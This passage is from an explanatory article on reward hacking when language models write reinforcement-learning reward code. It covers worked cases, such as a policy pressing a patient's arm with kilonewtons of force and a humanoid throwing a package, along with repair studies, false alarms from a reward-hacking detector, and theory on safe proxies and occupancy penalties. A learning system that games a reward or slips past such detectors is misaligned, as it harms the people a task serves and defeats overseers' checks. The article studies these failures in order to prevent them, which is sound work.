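Each term in the code is correct, but none accounts for force, so the policy loses no reward by pressing harder. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark of reward-search methods in which Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards, includes a similar case. In simulation, a policy scored well on the benchmark's own reward for the scratching task but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain.

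This counts as exploitation even though the tool reaches the itch, because the behaviour harms the person the task is supposed to help. It is also harder to notice than an agent walking in circles, because the reward code is missing a line, which a reviewer is less likely to spot than a suspicious one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* attributes part of the difficulty to task descriptions, which usually specify what to achieve but leave out much of how to achieve it.

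One response is to state more of the requirements in the prompt. *DrEureka* (2024), an extension of Eureka for policies that will run on real robots, adds safety instructions. For a walking robot, the prompt asks for a policy that is "as steady and stable as possible", and the resulting gaits look natural. For a hand that rotates a cube, the prompt gives a preferred speed of about 0.25 radians per second. This works for requirements someone thought of in advance, but a person might not think to mention that a robot shouldn't press on a patient's arm with extreme force.

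### Too little reward to learn from

A bonus can also be too small, or arrive too late, to guide an untrained policy. Claude Code's reward for the lifting task included this term, slightly simplified:

```python
lift_reward = is_grasped * tanh(height / 0.06)
```

The variable `is_grasped` is 1 if the gripper passes a test for holding the object and 0 otherwise. Unless the gripper passes, the policy earns no reward for raising the object and no success bonus, though it still earns rewards for approaching the object and opening the gripper to a suitable width. Je-Gal and colleagues object to making the main signal depend on a brittle yes-or-no test of grasping.

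Multiplying terms together has a similar effect. In Claude Code's reward for Ant, forward speed counts only in proportion to how upright the robot is and how well it faces the target:

```python
forward_reward = speed * heading * upright
```

If an untrained ant scores 0.3 on both heading and uprightness, it receives only 9% of the reward for its speed. The equivalent function for the humanoid robot adds separate rewards for posture, with weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. If each term peaks at 1, a humanoid that stands straight and faces the right way earns 2.3 per step without moving. Walking at one metre per second would add about 2.7, so good walking still earns more than standing. But the function subtracts 8 for ending the episode early, and a fall forfeits all later posture rewards. Early in training, a humanoid that tries to walk and falls therefore does worse than one that stands still.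 The humanoid reward combines a weak signal for walking with a substantial reward for standing still.

The reward for finishing the task can be too small as well. Eureka adds a fixed success bonus to the reward the language model writes. *Text2Touch* (2025), which applies the approach to a robot hand that manipulates objects by touch, notes that model-written rewards vary widely in scale, so a fixed bonus may be far too small for some of them. It instead lets the language model scale the success bonus and a penalty for early termination in the formula it writes. Without this change, none of the model-written rewards led to task success.

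When rewards are weak, the policy normally just fails, because it can get little reward. But if only the reward for completing the task is weak and rewards for something else are generous, the policy may learn well and pursue those other rewards instead, as in the box example.

### What the study covered

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* is the most detailed study of these mistakes. Wang and colleagues used nine MiniGrid environments and four continuous-control tasks, two with robot arms that reach for a target and two with running or hopping robots. They trained all policies with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeated most conditions with ten random seeds. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the reward code, except in one later comparison.

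They examined the functions that the model wrote in one attempt and identified three types of failure:

- reward flooding, where repeatable bonuses drown out the reward for finishing;
- misunderstanding of the environment, such as wrong action numbers or nonexistent fields;
- weak shaping, where the bonuses are too small to help.

The first two types recurred. Weak shaping was rarer and hard to distinguish from a training run that failed for other reasons. The list doesn't include missing requirements, probably because a grid world with a key, a door and a goal has few requirements to omit.

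The repair method first trains a policy on the language model's first reward function in a short trial of 500 episodes (200 for the robot tasks). If the success rate is below 95%, the language model receives its own code, the success rate, the mean reward, any automatic warnings and a fixed list of common mistakes, and rewrites the function. After at most three rounds, a new policy trains from scratch on the final version.

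The table gives results for the last 100 training episodes. Numbers are success rates in percent, except for the two locomotion tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, where they are average returns.

| Environment | No shaping | One attempt | After repair | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
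| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| MultiRoom-N6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Reacher | 65.0 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| FetchReach | 6.5 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 8.0 |
| HalfCheetah (return) | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,215 | 2,287 |
| Hopper (return) | 453 | 485 | 472 | 462 |

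Repair made a large difference on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor, where the agent must complete several steps in order and the code can check each one. It helped little on the hardest grids, which almost no policy solved under any reward. On LavaGap and FourRooms, policies did best with no shaping, so both the model's bonuses and the hand-written ones hurt performance.

In one DoorKey run, the model repaired its reward function over several revisions. The first version gave the agent 0.01 for every step it held the key, and led to 29% success in the trial. The model removed that bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further across the grid than before, which raised success to 67%. Larger bonuses for the key and the door raised it to 78%. The final version kept only one-time bonuses and penalized the agent for standing still too long, and its policy reached 99%. That policy trained for 3,000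 episodes and the earlier ones for 500, so the extra training may account for some of the final jump.

The choice of reward function also explains why results on DoorKey-8×8 varied so much. When Wang and colleagues trained policies on one function with ten seeds, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The standard deviation was 47.5 points when they used ten functions and one seed. In a more careful design that crossed five functions with five seeds, the function accounted for 96% of the variance, although the uncertainty interval ran from 66% to 100%. On KeyCorridor, the function accounted for about 50%, with an interval from 0% to 90%.

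### How much of the gain comes from the repair?

On DoorKey-8×8, success was 39 points higher after repair than with one attempt, and on KeyCorridor it was 55 points higher. Both differences are statistically significant. But the repair condition also included more policy training, more attempts at writing the code and a list of mistakes to avoid, any of which might have helped even without the diagnosis. Further experiments separate some of these factors.

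| Condition | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 58.3 | 31.2 |
| One attempt, with as many training episodes as the repair condition | 57.9 | 54.8 |
| Best of three independent attempts | 92.3 | 60.1 |
| Rewriting with only the success rate and mean reward | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Rewriting with those numbers and the fixed list of mistakes | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Full repair, with automatic warnings as well | 97.6 | 86.7 |

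More training alone doesn't explain the DoorKey gain, but it may explain part of the KeyCorridor gain. Asking for a better function based only on the numbers did not help much on DoorKey and was worse than a single attempt on KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of advice, such as not to add per-step bonuses, recovered much of the gain. The automatic warnings, which depend on how the trial went, added another 10 points on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor, but neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. Most of the 10-point gap comes from one of the ten DoorKey runs without warnings, which reached only 1% success.

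If a general list of mistakes accounts for most of the improvement, the model could be given that list from the start. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter comparison in which the first prompt already contained the list and a full description of the environment. With this prompt, Haiku's first attempts averaged 79.2% on DoorKey and 52.1% on KeyCorridor, each about 21 points higher than with the original prompt. The researchers then compared policies trained on the first function with policies trained on the repaired version, using the same seeds. They also included two stronger models, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

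| Model and task | First attempt | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 |
| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Opus 5, DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 |

None of the six differences is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, which is needed because each added comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. Opus 5 on KeyCorridor comes closest, with repair helping on four of the ten seeds and making no difference on the other six. If repair had no effect, four differences would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Multiplying that probability by six comparisons gives 0.75, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. With so few seeds that differ, the test had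 little chance of detecting a real effect. The results are compatible with repair helping some models on some tasks, but they don't establish it.

A simple search did about as well as the repair method with the same number of model calls and training episodes. It generated two reward functions, chose the better one after a short trial, tried two revisions based only on numerical results, and trained on the best function. The search averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for repair, but neither difference is statistically significant.

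The headline figure for KeyCorridor, 86.7%, also looks high next to the study's other results. Smaller reruns with the default settings, using three to five seeds each, averaged between 35% and 71%, so luck may explain much of it. The DoorKey-8×8 result seems solid, since similar reruns averaged 93% or more.

### The detector and its false alarms

The automatic warnings depend on three rules. The first triggers a warning about reward hacking when mean reward per episode is above 0.5 but success is below 20%. The second triggers a warning about weak shaping when both are low. The third detects stalled learning, but only after more than 1,000 episodes, so it could never apply in the 500-episode trials.

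A fixed threshold of 0.5 doesn't account for how the policy earned the reward. In the DoorKey run described above, one revision raised the one-time bonuses for the key and the door to 0.5 each. An agent that has learned to fetch the key and open the door, but not yet to reach the goal, would earn 1.0 per episode with no successes. The rule would flag this agent even though it can't collect either bonus twice and is making good progress.

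Wang and colleagues tested whether the warnings help by removing one rule at a time and repeating the whole procedure with three seeds. The table shows average success rates in percent.

| Environment | All rules | No reward-hacking rule | No weak-shaping rule | No stalled-learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 93 | 95 | 64 | 97 |
| KeyCorridor | 71 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
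| UnlockPickup | 21 | 25 | 23 | 23 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the rise on KeyCorridor without the reward-hacking rule to false alarms. They kept the rule in their main method because it catches serious flooding, but they recommend disabling it or raising its threshold when a trial shows useful progress despite low early success.

The last column is a reason for caution about that interpretation. The stalled-learning rule couldn't apply in these trials, so removing it didn't change the procedure, yet the KeyCorridor average fell from 71% to 18%. If chance can produce a drop of 53 points, it could also explain the rise of 29. A separate test of the threshold doesn't support the false-alarm explanation either. Raising the threshold for mean reward from 0.5 to 1.0 should have led to fewer warnings and better results on KeyCorridor, but average success fell from 53% to 48%. Lowering the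 threshold to 0.3 raised average success to 74%. These averages are also very noisy, since they come from at most five seeds.

The evidence for false alarms is much stronger on HalfCheetah and Hopper. These tasks have no yes-or-no test of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero in every trial, even when returns were around 2,000. The reward-hacking warning therefore appeared in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of its reward function. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule for these tasks with one that checks whether the return falls or stagnates during the trial. The false alarms stopped, but the policies did not clearly improve. On Hopper, the repair method averaged a return of 525 with the faulty warnings and 472 with the new rule. Training on the environment's default reward for the same total number of episodes gave 882.

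## When is an imperfect reward function safe to optimise?

Reward code nearly always leaves something out, but some omissions are harmless. Researchers have worked out mathematically when an imperfect reward function is safe to optimise, and their results apply whether a person, a language model or a learning algorithm produced it. The researchers assume that some *true reward* R captures the intended task, even if nobody can write it down, and that the policy trains on a proxy R̃ instead.

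Most of the results use a policy's *visit distribution*, μ_π(s, a), which is the share of its time that the policy π spends taking action a in state s. With a discount factor, later steps count for less. The policy's average reward is then

J(π, R) = Σ μ_π(s, a) · R(s, a)

where the sum runs over all states and actions. J equals the expected discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ, so it ranks policies in the same order as their returns.

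### Unhackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues look for the strongest possible guarantee. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J(π, R̃) < J(π′, R̃) and J(π, R) > J(π′, R)

Switching from π to π′ would then raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*. The definition permits ties, so an unhackable proxy may give equal reward to two policies whose true rewards differ, as long as it never ranks a pair in the opposite order to the true reward.

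A plain success test looks as if it should qualify. Suppose a robot can deliver a box (true reward 3), carry it halfway (1) or leave it where it is (0), and the proxy is 1 for delivery and 0 otherwise. The proxy ignores the difference between the last two outcomes, but it doesn't put any outcome above a better one. The trouble starts with policies whose outcomes vary from episode to episode:

| Policy | Delivers | Carries halfway | Leaves it | Proxy reward | True reward |
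|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Policy A has the higher success rate, but B is better by the true reward. The success test is therefore hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every proxy is hackable. If policies can choose actions at random, with any probabilities, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. The proof covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, regardless of how actions change the state, as long as rewards don't depend on earlier history.

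This is because J is linear in the visit distribution. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit shares, J is a weighted sum of those coordinates, so each reward function has one direction of steepest increase, which is the same at every point. If R̃ and R have different directions, some move increases J under R̃ and decreases it under R. A policy that takes every action with nonzero probability can move a little in any direction, including that one.

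Nonlinear functions can avoid the conflict. In a post that summarises the paper and shares its title, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse compares tanh and ReLU, two functions common in neural networks. Tanh rises everywhere, while ReLU is zero for negative inputs and rises for positive ones. ReLU stays flat during some of tanh's increases but never falls where tanh rises, so it is a safe simplification of tanh. A linear function can't be flat in one region and sloped in another, so rewards can't be simplified in this way.

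The result changes if the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as the deterministic ones, which always take the same action in the same state. Every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without making them all equal, as long as at least two policies on the list have different visit distributions. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean or skip each of three rooms. If every room is worth 1, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more in total.

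Ignoring differences in value can be safe too, if the differences are small enough. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the third room is worth 3 instead, cleaning the first two gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the third alone (2 versus 1) but is worth less (2.5 versus 3).

The exception is of little use for reward code, because standard training algorithms adjust action probabilities continuously rather than choosing from a finite list. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* notes that such proxies exist essentially because one can change the true reward very slightly without reversing any ranking on the list, which doesn't help a designer who wants to leave out something substantial. The theorem still applies if one considers only near-optimal policies, nearly deterministic ones, or those close to a given policy, because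 each of these sets allows small policy changes in every direction.

However, a designer who knows that a proxy is hackable still knows little about how much harm to expect, because the definition counts reversals of any size, including ones that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing reward could be hackable merely because a policy that solves climate change exists, even though an agent is very unlikely to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They also cite experiments by Pan and others in which optimising hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings but not in the other four. The theorem does rule out certifying a simplified reward function as safe for every policy, so a useful guarantee has to limit either the kind of simplification or the policies that training can reach.

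### Potential-based shaping

A reward function that ranks all policies as the true reward does is safe, and designers can add shaping bonuses without disturbing the ranking. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the *potential*, that gives each state a number, usually higher for states closer to success. For every step from state s to state s′, the agent then receives a bonus of

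F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the base reward. Roughly, it gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses the same amount by moving back.

Over a whole episode, nearly all the bonuses cancel. For three steps, the discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general form for an episode of T steps, where G is the return under the base reward and G′ the return with shaping:

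G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The policy doesn't affect the starting state s₀, so the last term is the same for every policy. The term γ^T Φ(s_T) could differ, because it depends on where and when the episode ends. In an endless task, discounting shrinks it to zero. In a task with episodes, the standard solution is to set the potential to zero in every final state, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, and to do the same when the episode ends at a time limit.

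The box-carrying reward can use a potential of 1 for touching the box, in place of 0.1 for every step of contact:

```python
def compute_reward(was_touching, touching_box,
                   delivered, timed_out, gamma):
    episode_over = delivered or timed_out
    before = 1.0 if was_touching else 0.0
    after = 1.0 if touching_box and not episode_over else 0.0
    reward = gamma * after - before
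    if delivered:
        reward += 5.0
    return reward
```

With γ = 1, the agent receives 1 when it first touches the box and nothing while it holds on, and it loses the 1 when the episode ends.

| Behaviour | Return with 0.1 per step of contact | Return with the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Never finds the box | 0 | 0 |
| Delivers at step 20 | 6.5 | 5 |
| Holds the box, never delivers | 9.5 | 0 |
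| Holds the box, delivers at step 100 | 14.5 | 5 |

An agent now earns nothing for holding the box, but an untrained agent still gets an immediate reward for finding it. If the code ignored `timed_out` when applying the condition on final states, an agent that held the box until the end would keep its bonus. That wouldn't change the best policy with a potential of 1, but with a potential of 6, holding the box would earn 6 and delivering it only 5.

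The last row of the table shows the method's main limitation. Delivery at step 100 earns as much as delivery at step 20, although the designer wants the box delivered promptly. Shaping preserves the ranking under the base reward, and without discounting, that ranking doesn't depend on speed. With γ = 0.99, delivery is worth 1.85 at step 100 and 4.13 at step 20, so the optimal policy delivers promptly. But no choice of potential would stop the itch-scratching robot from pressing too hard, because its base reward doesn't depend on force.

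Ng and colleagues' theorem also explains some well-known failures. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the paper, describes a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998. They rewarded it for driving towards a goal and didn't penalise it for driving away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. In Klassen's simplified version, every step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step in the right direction earns an extra 3. A step forward then earns +2 and a step back −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes back and forth. If the extra reward is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each state on the way to the goal, the step back earns −4 and the pair totals −2, as it did without shaping.

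Individual steps of a loop can still earn positive bonuses, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still in a state with potential −10 receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 at every step. But the discounted total for the episode is still −Φ(s₀), however long the agent stands there, so a rule that flags any repeatable positive reward as exploitable would raise a false alarm.

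Conversely, a bonus that depends only on the transition must be potential-based (apart from rescaling the reward) if it is to preserve the optimal policies in every environment and for every base reward. Other bonuses can be harmless in a particular task, but somebody has to check that task. The one-time key bonus in DoorKey is almost potential-based. Without discounting, it works like a potential of 0.2 for having picked up the key, except that the code never subtracts the 0.2 afterwards, so an agent that picks up the key but doesn't finish the task still keeps the bonus.

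The theorem leaves the choice of Φ open. Klassen notes that the ideal potential of a state is the best return the agent can achieve from it. For a grid world in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, a reasonable estimate is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. He also notes that shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones, which matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum. A reward search could therefore ask the language model to write only Φ and use fixed code to compute the bonuses. A poor potential might slow learning, but it couldn't make holding the box worth more than delivering it.

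### Small average errors

Potential-based shaping requires a correct base reward. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied whether a reward function is safe to train on if its average error is small when compared with correct rewards on a set of recorded steps. They measure the outcome by *regret*, the gap in true return between the best policy and the trained one. They show that for any fixed average error above zero, some data distributions still allow high regret. They call this an *error-regret mismatch*.

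For example, suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward code is correct except in states that make up 0.1% of the data, where it returns 1 instead of 0. The average error is 0.001. The best policy avoids these states and earns 0.9 per step, but a policy that goes to them and stays there earns about 1 per step according to the code. Training favours the second policy, whose true reward is about 0. The regret is about 0.9 per step, 900 times the average error.

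A short calculation shows what went wrong. Let D(s, a) be the share of each state and action in the data, ε the average error on the data, and C the largest value of μ_π(s, a)/D(s, a), that is, how many times more often the policy visits a state and action than they occur in the data. Then

|J(π, R̃) − J(π, R)| ≤ Σ μ_π(s, a) · |R̃(s, a) − R(s, a)| ≤ C · ε

In the example, the policy spends nearly all its time in states that make up a thousandth of the data, so C is about 1,000 and the error can grow from 0.001 to about 1.

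The same inequality gives a simple version of the theorem's positive half, that a small enough average error guarantees low regret if the data cover every state-action pair. Suppose each pair makes up at least a share d of the data. Then C is at most 1/d for every policy, so any policy's proxy return differs from its true return by at most ε/d. If training finds the policy with the highest proxy return, that return may be too high by up to ε/d, and the best policy's proxy return may be too low by up to the same amount. The regret is therefore at most 2ε/d.

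That guarantee is hard to use. With d = 0.001, keeping regret below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00005. If there are a million equally common combinations of state and action, the average error has to be below 0.00000005. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, so no dataset contains all of them.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same shift in language models trained with learned rewards. The reward model learns from the starting policy's outputs, then scores a policy whose outputs move further and further from them. Retraining the reward model repeatedly during policy training, with more weight on examples the current policy is more likely to produce, improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. Reward code cannot be retrained this way, but a designer can check it on trajectories from the policy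 trained with it as well as on older recordings.

A mild penalty for leaving the data may not make an imperfect reward function safe to optimise. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) considers policies that maximise reward minus a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The best such policy gives each output a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β), where r is the output's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose all outputs are equally good, but the reward model overrates 0.1% of them by 1. With β = 1, their share rises only to about 0.3%. With β = 0.1, they are favoured by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and their share rises to 96%.

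### Correlation with the true reward

A designer who can't cover every state might still keep the trained policy near states where the proxy works. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this idea into a guarantee, starting from how people choose proxies. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated when people drive normally. But a policy that maximised average speed made self-driving cars block the on-ramps. Highway traffic flowed freely while the cars stuck behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

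Laidlaw and colleagues call R̃ an *r-correlated proxy* if it correlates with R at r > 0 over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Elsewhere, R̃ and R can differ by any amount. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. This standard is more forgiving than unhackability, since a policy that improves only a little doesn't count as hacking.

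Their bound takes four steps to derive.

1. Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Call the results Z̃ (proxy) and Z (true). Their correlation r is then the reference policy's average of Z̃ · Z.
2. Let E = Z̃ − rZ, the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't account for. Under the reference policy, E has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
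3. Under a new policy π, the average of E equals Σ (μ_π − μ_ref) · E, because its average under the reference policy is zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this sum to √((1 − r²) · χ²), where

   χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)² / μ_ref

   measures how far the visit distribution has moved.
4. The average of E is also the average of Z̃ minus r times the average of Z. Rearranging gives

   true improvement ≥ (1/r) · [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

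Both improvements are relative to the reference policy, and each is in units of its reward's standard deviation under that policy. The bound applies only if the reference policy can visit every state-action pair that π visits, because otherwise χ² is infinite.

Suppose the proxy splits the states into two groups, high and low, and the reference policy spends half its time in each. A new policy makes a modest change, spending 60% of its time in the high group but dividing its time within each group as before. The proxy improves by 0.2 standard deviations, and χ² is 0.04. With a correlation of r = 0.9, the true reward improves by at least 0.125 standard deviations. With r = 0.5, the guaranteed improvement falls to 0.054. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the largest guarantee possible for a given χ² shrinks as r falls, even though the bound includes a factor of 1/r.

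If a policy instead spends all its time in a state that the reference policy visits 0.1% of the time, χ² is 999. With r = 0.9, the proxy reward would have to increase by almost 14 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement in the true reward.

The original box-carrying code, which gives 0.1 per step of contact, shows that a high correlation with the true reward does not by itself make a reward function safe to optimise. If the reference policy always delivers at step 20, the true reward is 5 for delivery, and γ = 0.99, the code's reward and the true reward have a correlation of 0.997 over the states the policy visits. Yet, as the first worked example found, a policy that holds the box and never delivers it earns a higher return under the code's reward than one that delivers it.

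The penalty for leaving the reference policy's habits does catch the exploit. Holding raises the proxy by less than 0.01 standard deviations. But the agent spends most of its time in a state that the reference policy passes through in a single step, which makes χ² about 35 and the penalty about 0.42. (This counts states only, which is valid when rewards don't depend on the action, and treats all finished episodes as one resting state.)

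Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train policies to maximise

J(π, R̃) − λ · √χ², with λ = σ̃ · √(1 − r²)

where σ̃ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. Staying with the reference policy scores the same as before, so a policy that scores higher must also have a higher true reward, provided that r is right. There may be no such policy. For any r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero.

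### Testing the penalty

Language model training usually penalises the KL divergence between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the two policies visit each state, because slightly different actions can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step had action probabilities close to the reference policy's, but it pushed the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The researchers also replace KL with χ², which much more heavily penalises visits to states that the reference policy rarely reaches.

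Exact visit distributions are impossible to compute in a large environment, so ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization) trains a second network to tell the two policies' visits apart. ORPO uses that network's output to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state and action.

The researchers tested ORPO in five environments. Two were traffic and diabetes treatment, with the cost of insulin as the proxy in the diabetes task. The third was a pandemic simulation whose proxy left out the political damage from restrictions. The fourth was a chatbot task, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The fifth was a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler, which makes every plant appear watered.

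The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and diabetes figures are in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
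| Proxy, KL penalty on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | (same as actions) | 6.86 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

(In the chatbot task, each response counts as a single action, so penalties on visits and on actions are the same.)

Every proxy led to reward hacking without a penalty, but every policy trained with the χ² penalty on visits did better than the reference policy. For diabetes treatment, nearly all of the gain came from comparing visits instead of actions. Switching from KL to χ² added little there but mattered more on the tomato task.

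The method captured about 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward for traffic and 86% for diabetes treatment, but only 11% for the pandemic. The pandemic proxy lacks an entire term of the true reward. Staying near the reference policy can limit the damage from that omission, but it gives the policy no information about the missing term.

The table shows the best result for each type of penalty across several penalty strengths. The researchers picked the best strength using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. They report that penalties on visits and χ² penalties also tended to work over a wider range of strengths, so the strength needs less precise tuning.

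### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, a different group from the one behind MLREF, build on this work. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them:

max over π of [ min over R of J(π, R) ]

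The inner minimum has an exact formula. After rescaling, any such reward can be written as r · Z̃ + √(1 − r²) · W, where W has variance 1 and no correlation with the proxy. The policy's average of the first part is r · a, where a is its proxy improvement. The worst W assigns low values wherever the policy has increased its visits for reasons unrelated to the proxy. This gives

worst-case improvement = r · a − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − a²)

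Unlike ORPO's penalty, this one leaves out the part of the shift that follows the proxy. In the two-group example, the policy moved to high-reward states without changing anything else, so χ² and a² are both 0.04 and the penalty is zero. This raises the guaranteed improvement at r = 0.9 from 0.125 to 0.18 standard deviations. For the policy that stays in the 0.1% state, the penalty hardly changes, because almost none of that shift follows the proxy.

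Liu and colleagues tested the method on the same five environments. It achieved better worst-case returns than ORPO, which is expected because it trains for worst-case return and ORPO doesn't. The more informative result is that its true rewards were competitive. They also found that the original ORPO policies visited some states that the reference policy never visited, where no guarantee applies, because ORPO hadn't trained its second network enough to identify them. More training reduced these visits substantially, so some of the original method's weakness came from its estimates rather than the theory.

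A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. The worst-case weights show which features a policy neglects, and this could help a designer revise the reward. This version performed worse when the true reward depended on features that were missing from training, whereas the general version's performance dropped only slightly. Model-written reward code would often fit this version easily because it is often a weighted sum of named terms, but a language model that forgets a requirement also leaves it out of the list of features.

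Both methods need a value for r, and nobody can calculate it without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The value they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes treatment. This avoids using the true reward, but it doesn't measure the actual correlation, and the guarantee may fail if the chosen value is too high. For reward code, a person could estimate r by scoring a sample of steps from the reference policy.

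The reference policy is a bigger obstacle, because systems such as Eureka often train from scratch on tasks that no existing policy can do. If the reference policy never delivers the box, a policy that does deliver it visits a state with no reference data, so χ² is infinite and the bound can't distinguish a success from an exploit.

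## Why can a fixed fitness score choose a reward that is exploited?

A plain success rate can distinguish delivering the box from merely holding it, even without a reference policy. Suppose a reward search compares the original box-carrying code with the potential-based version. The policy trained on the original code holds the box until time runs out and gets a return of 9.5, while the other policy delivers it and gets 5. Because those returns come from different reward functions, the search compares success rates instead. These are 0% and 100%, so it discards the original code even if nobody has found its flaw.

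A success rate catches any exploit that leaves the goal unreached, such as the DoorKey agent walking in circles, but it misses exploits that reach the goal in a way the designer would reject. Suppose the box contains glassware, and the search compares two other reward functions. Under the first, the policy carries the box and delivers it in 90% of episodes, running out of time in the rest. Under the second, the policy throws the box, which lands on the target in 95% of episodes. A search that scores only success picks the reward function that teaches throwing.

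Further iterations make this worse. In a system like Eureka, the next 16 reward functions are all revisions of the one that taught the policy to throw. The score rises if a revision improves the policy's aim and will probably fall if it brings back carrying.

### The humanoid that threw the package

Lee and colleagues observed this kind of failure in simulation. They instructed a humanoid robot to walk up to a package, stand behind it, and push it to a goal while staying in contact with it. Trained with Eureka's reward code, the humanoid threw the package to the goal, and the benchmark counted 95% of its episodes as successes.

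Their own system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), selects reward functions by how well the policy follows the instruction. It works as follows:

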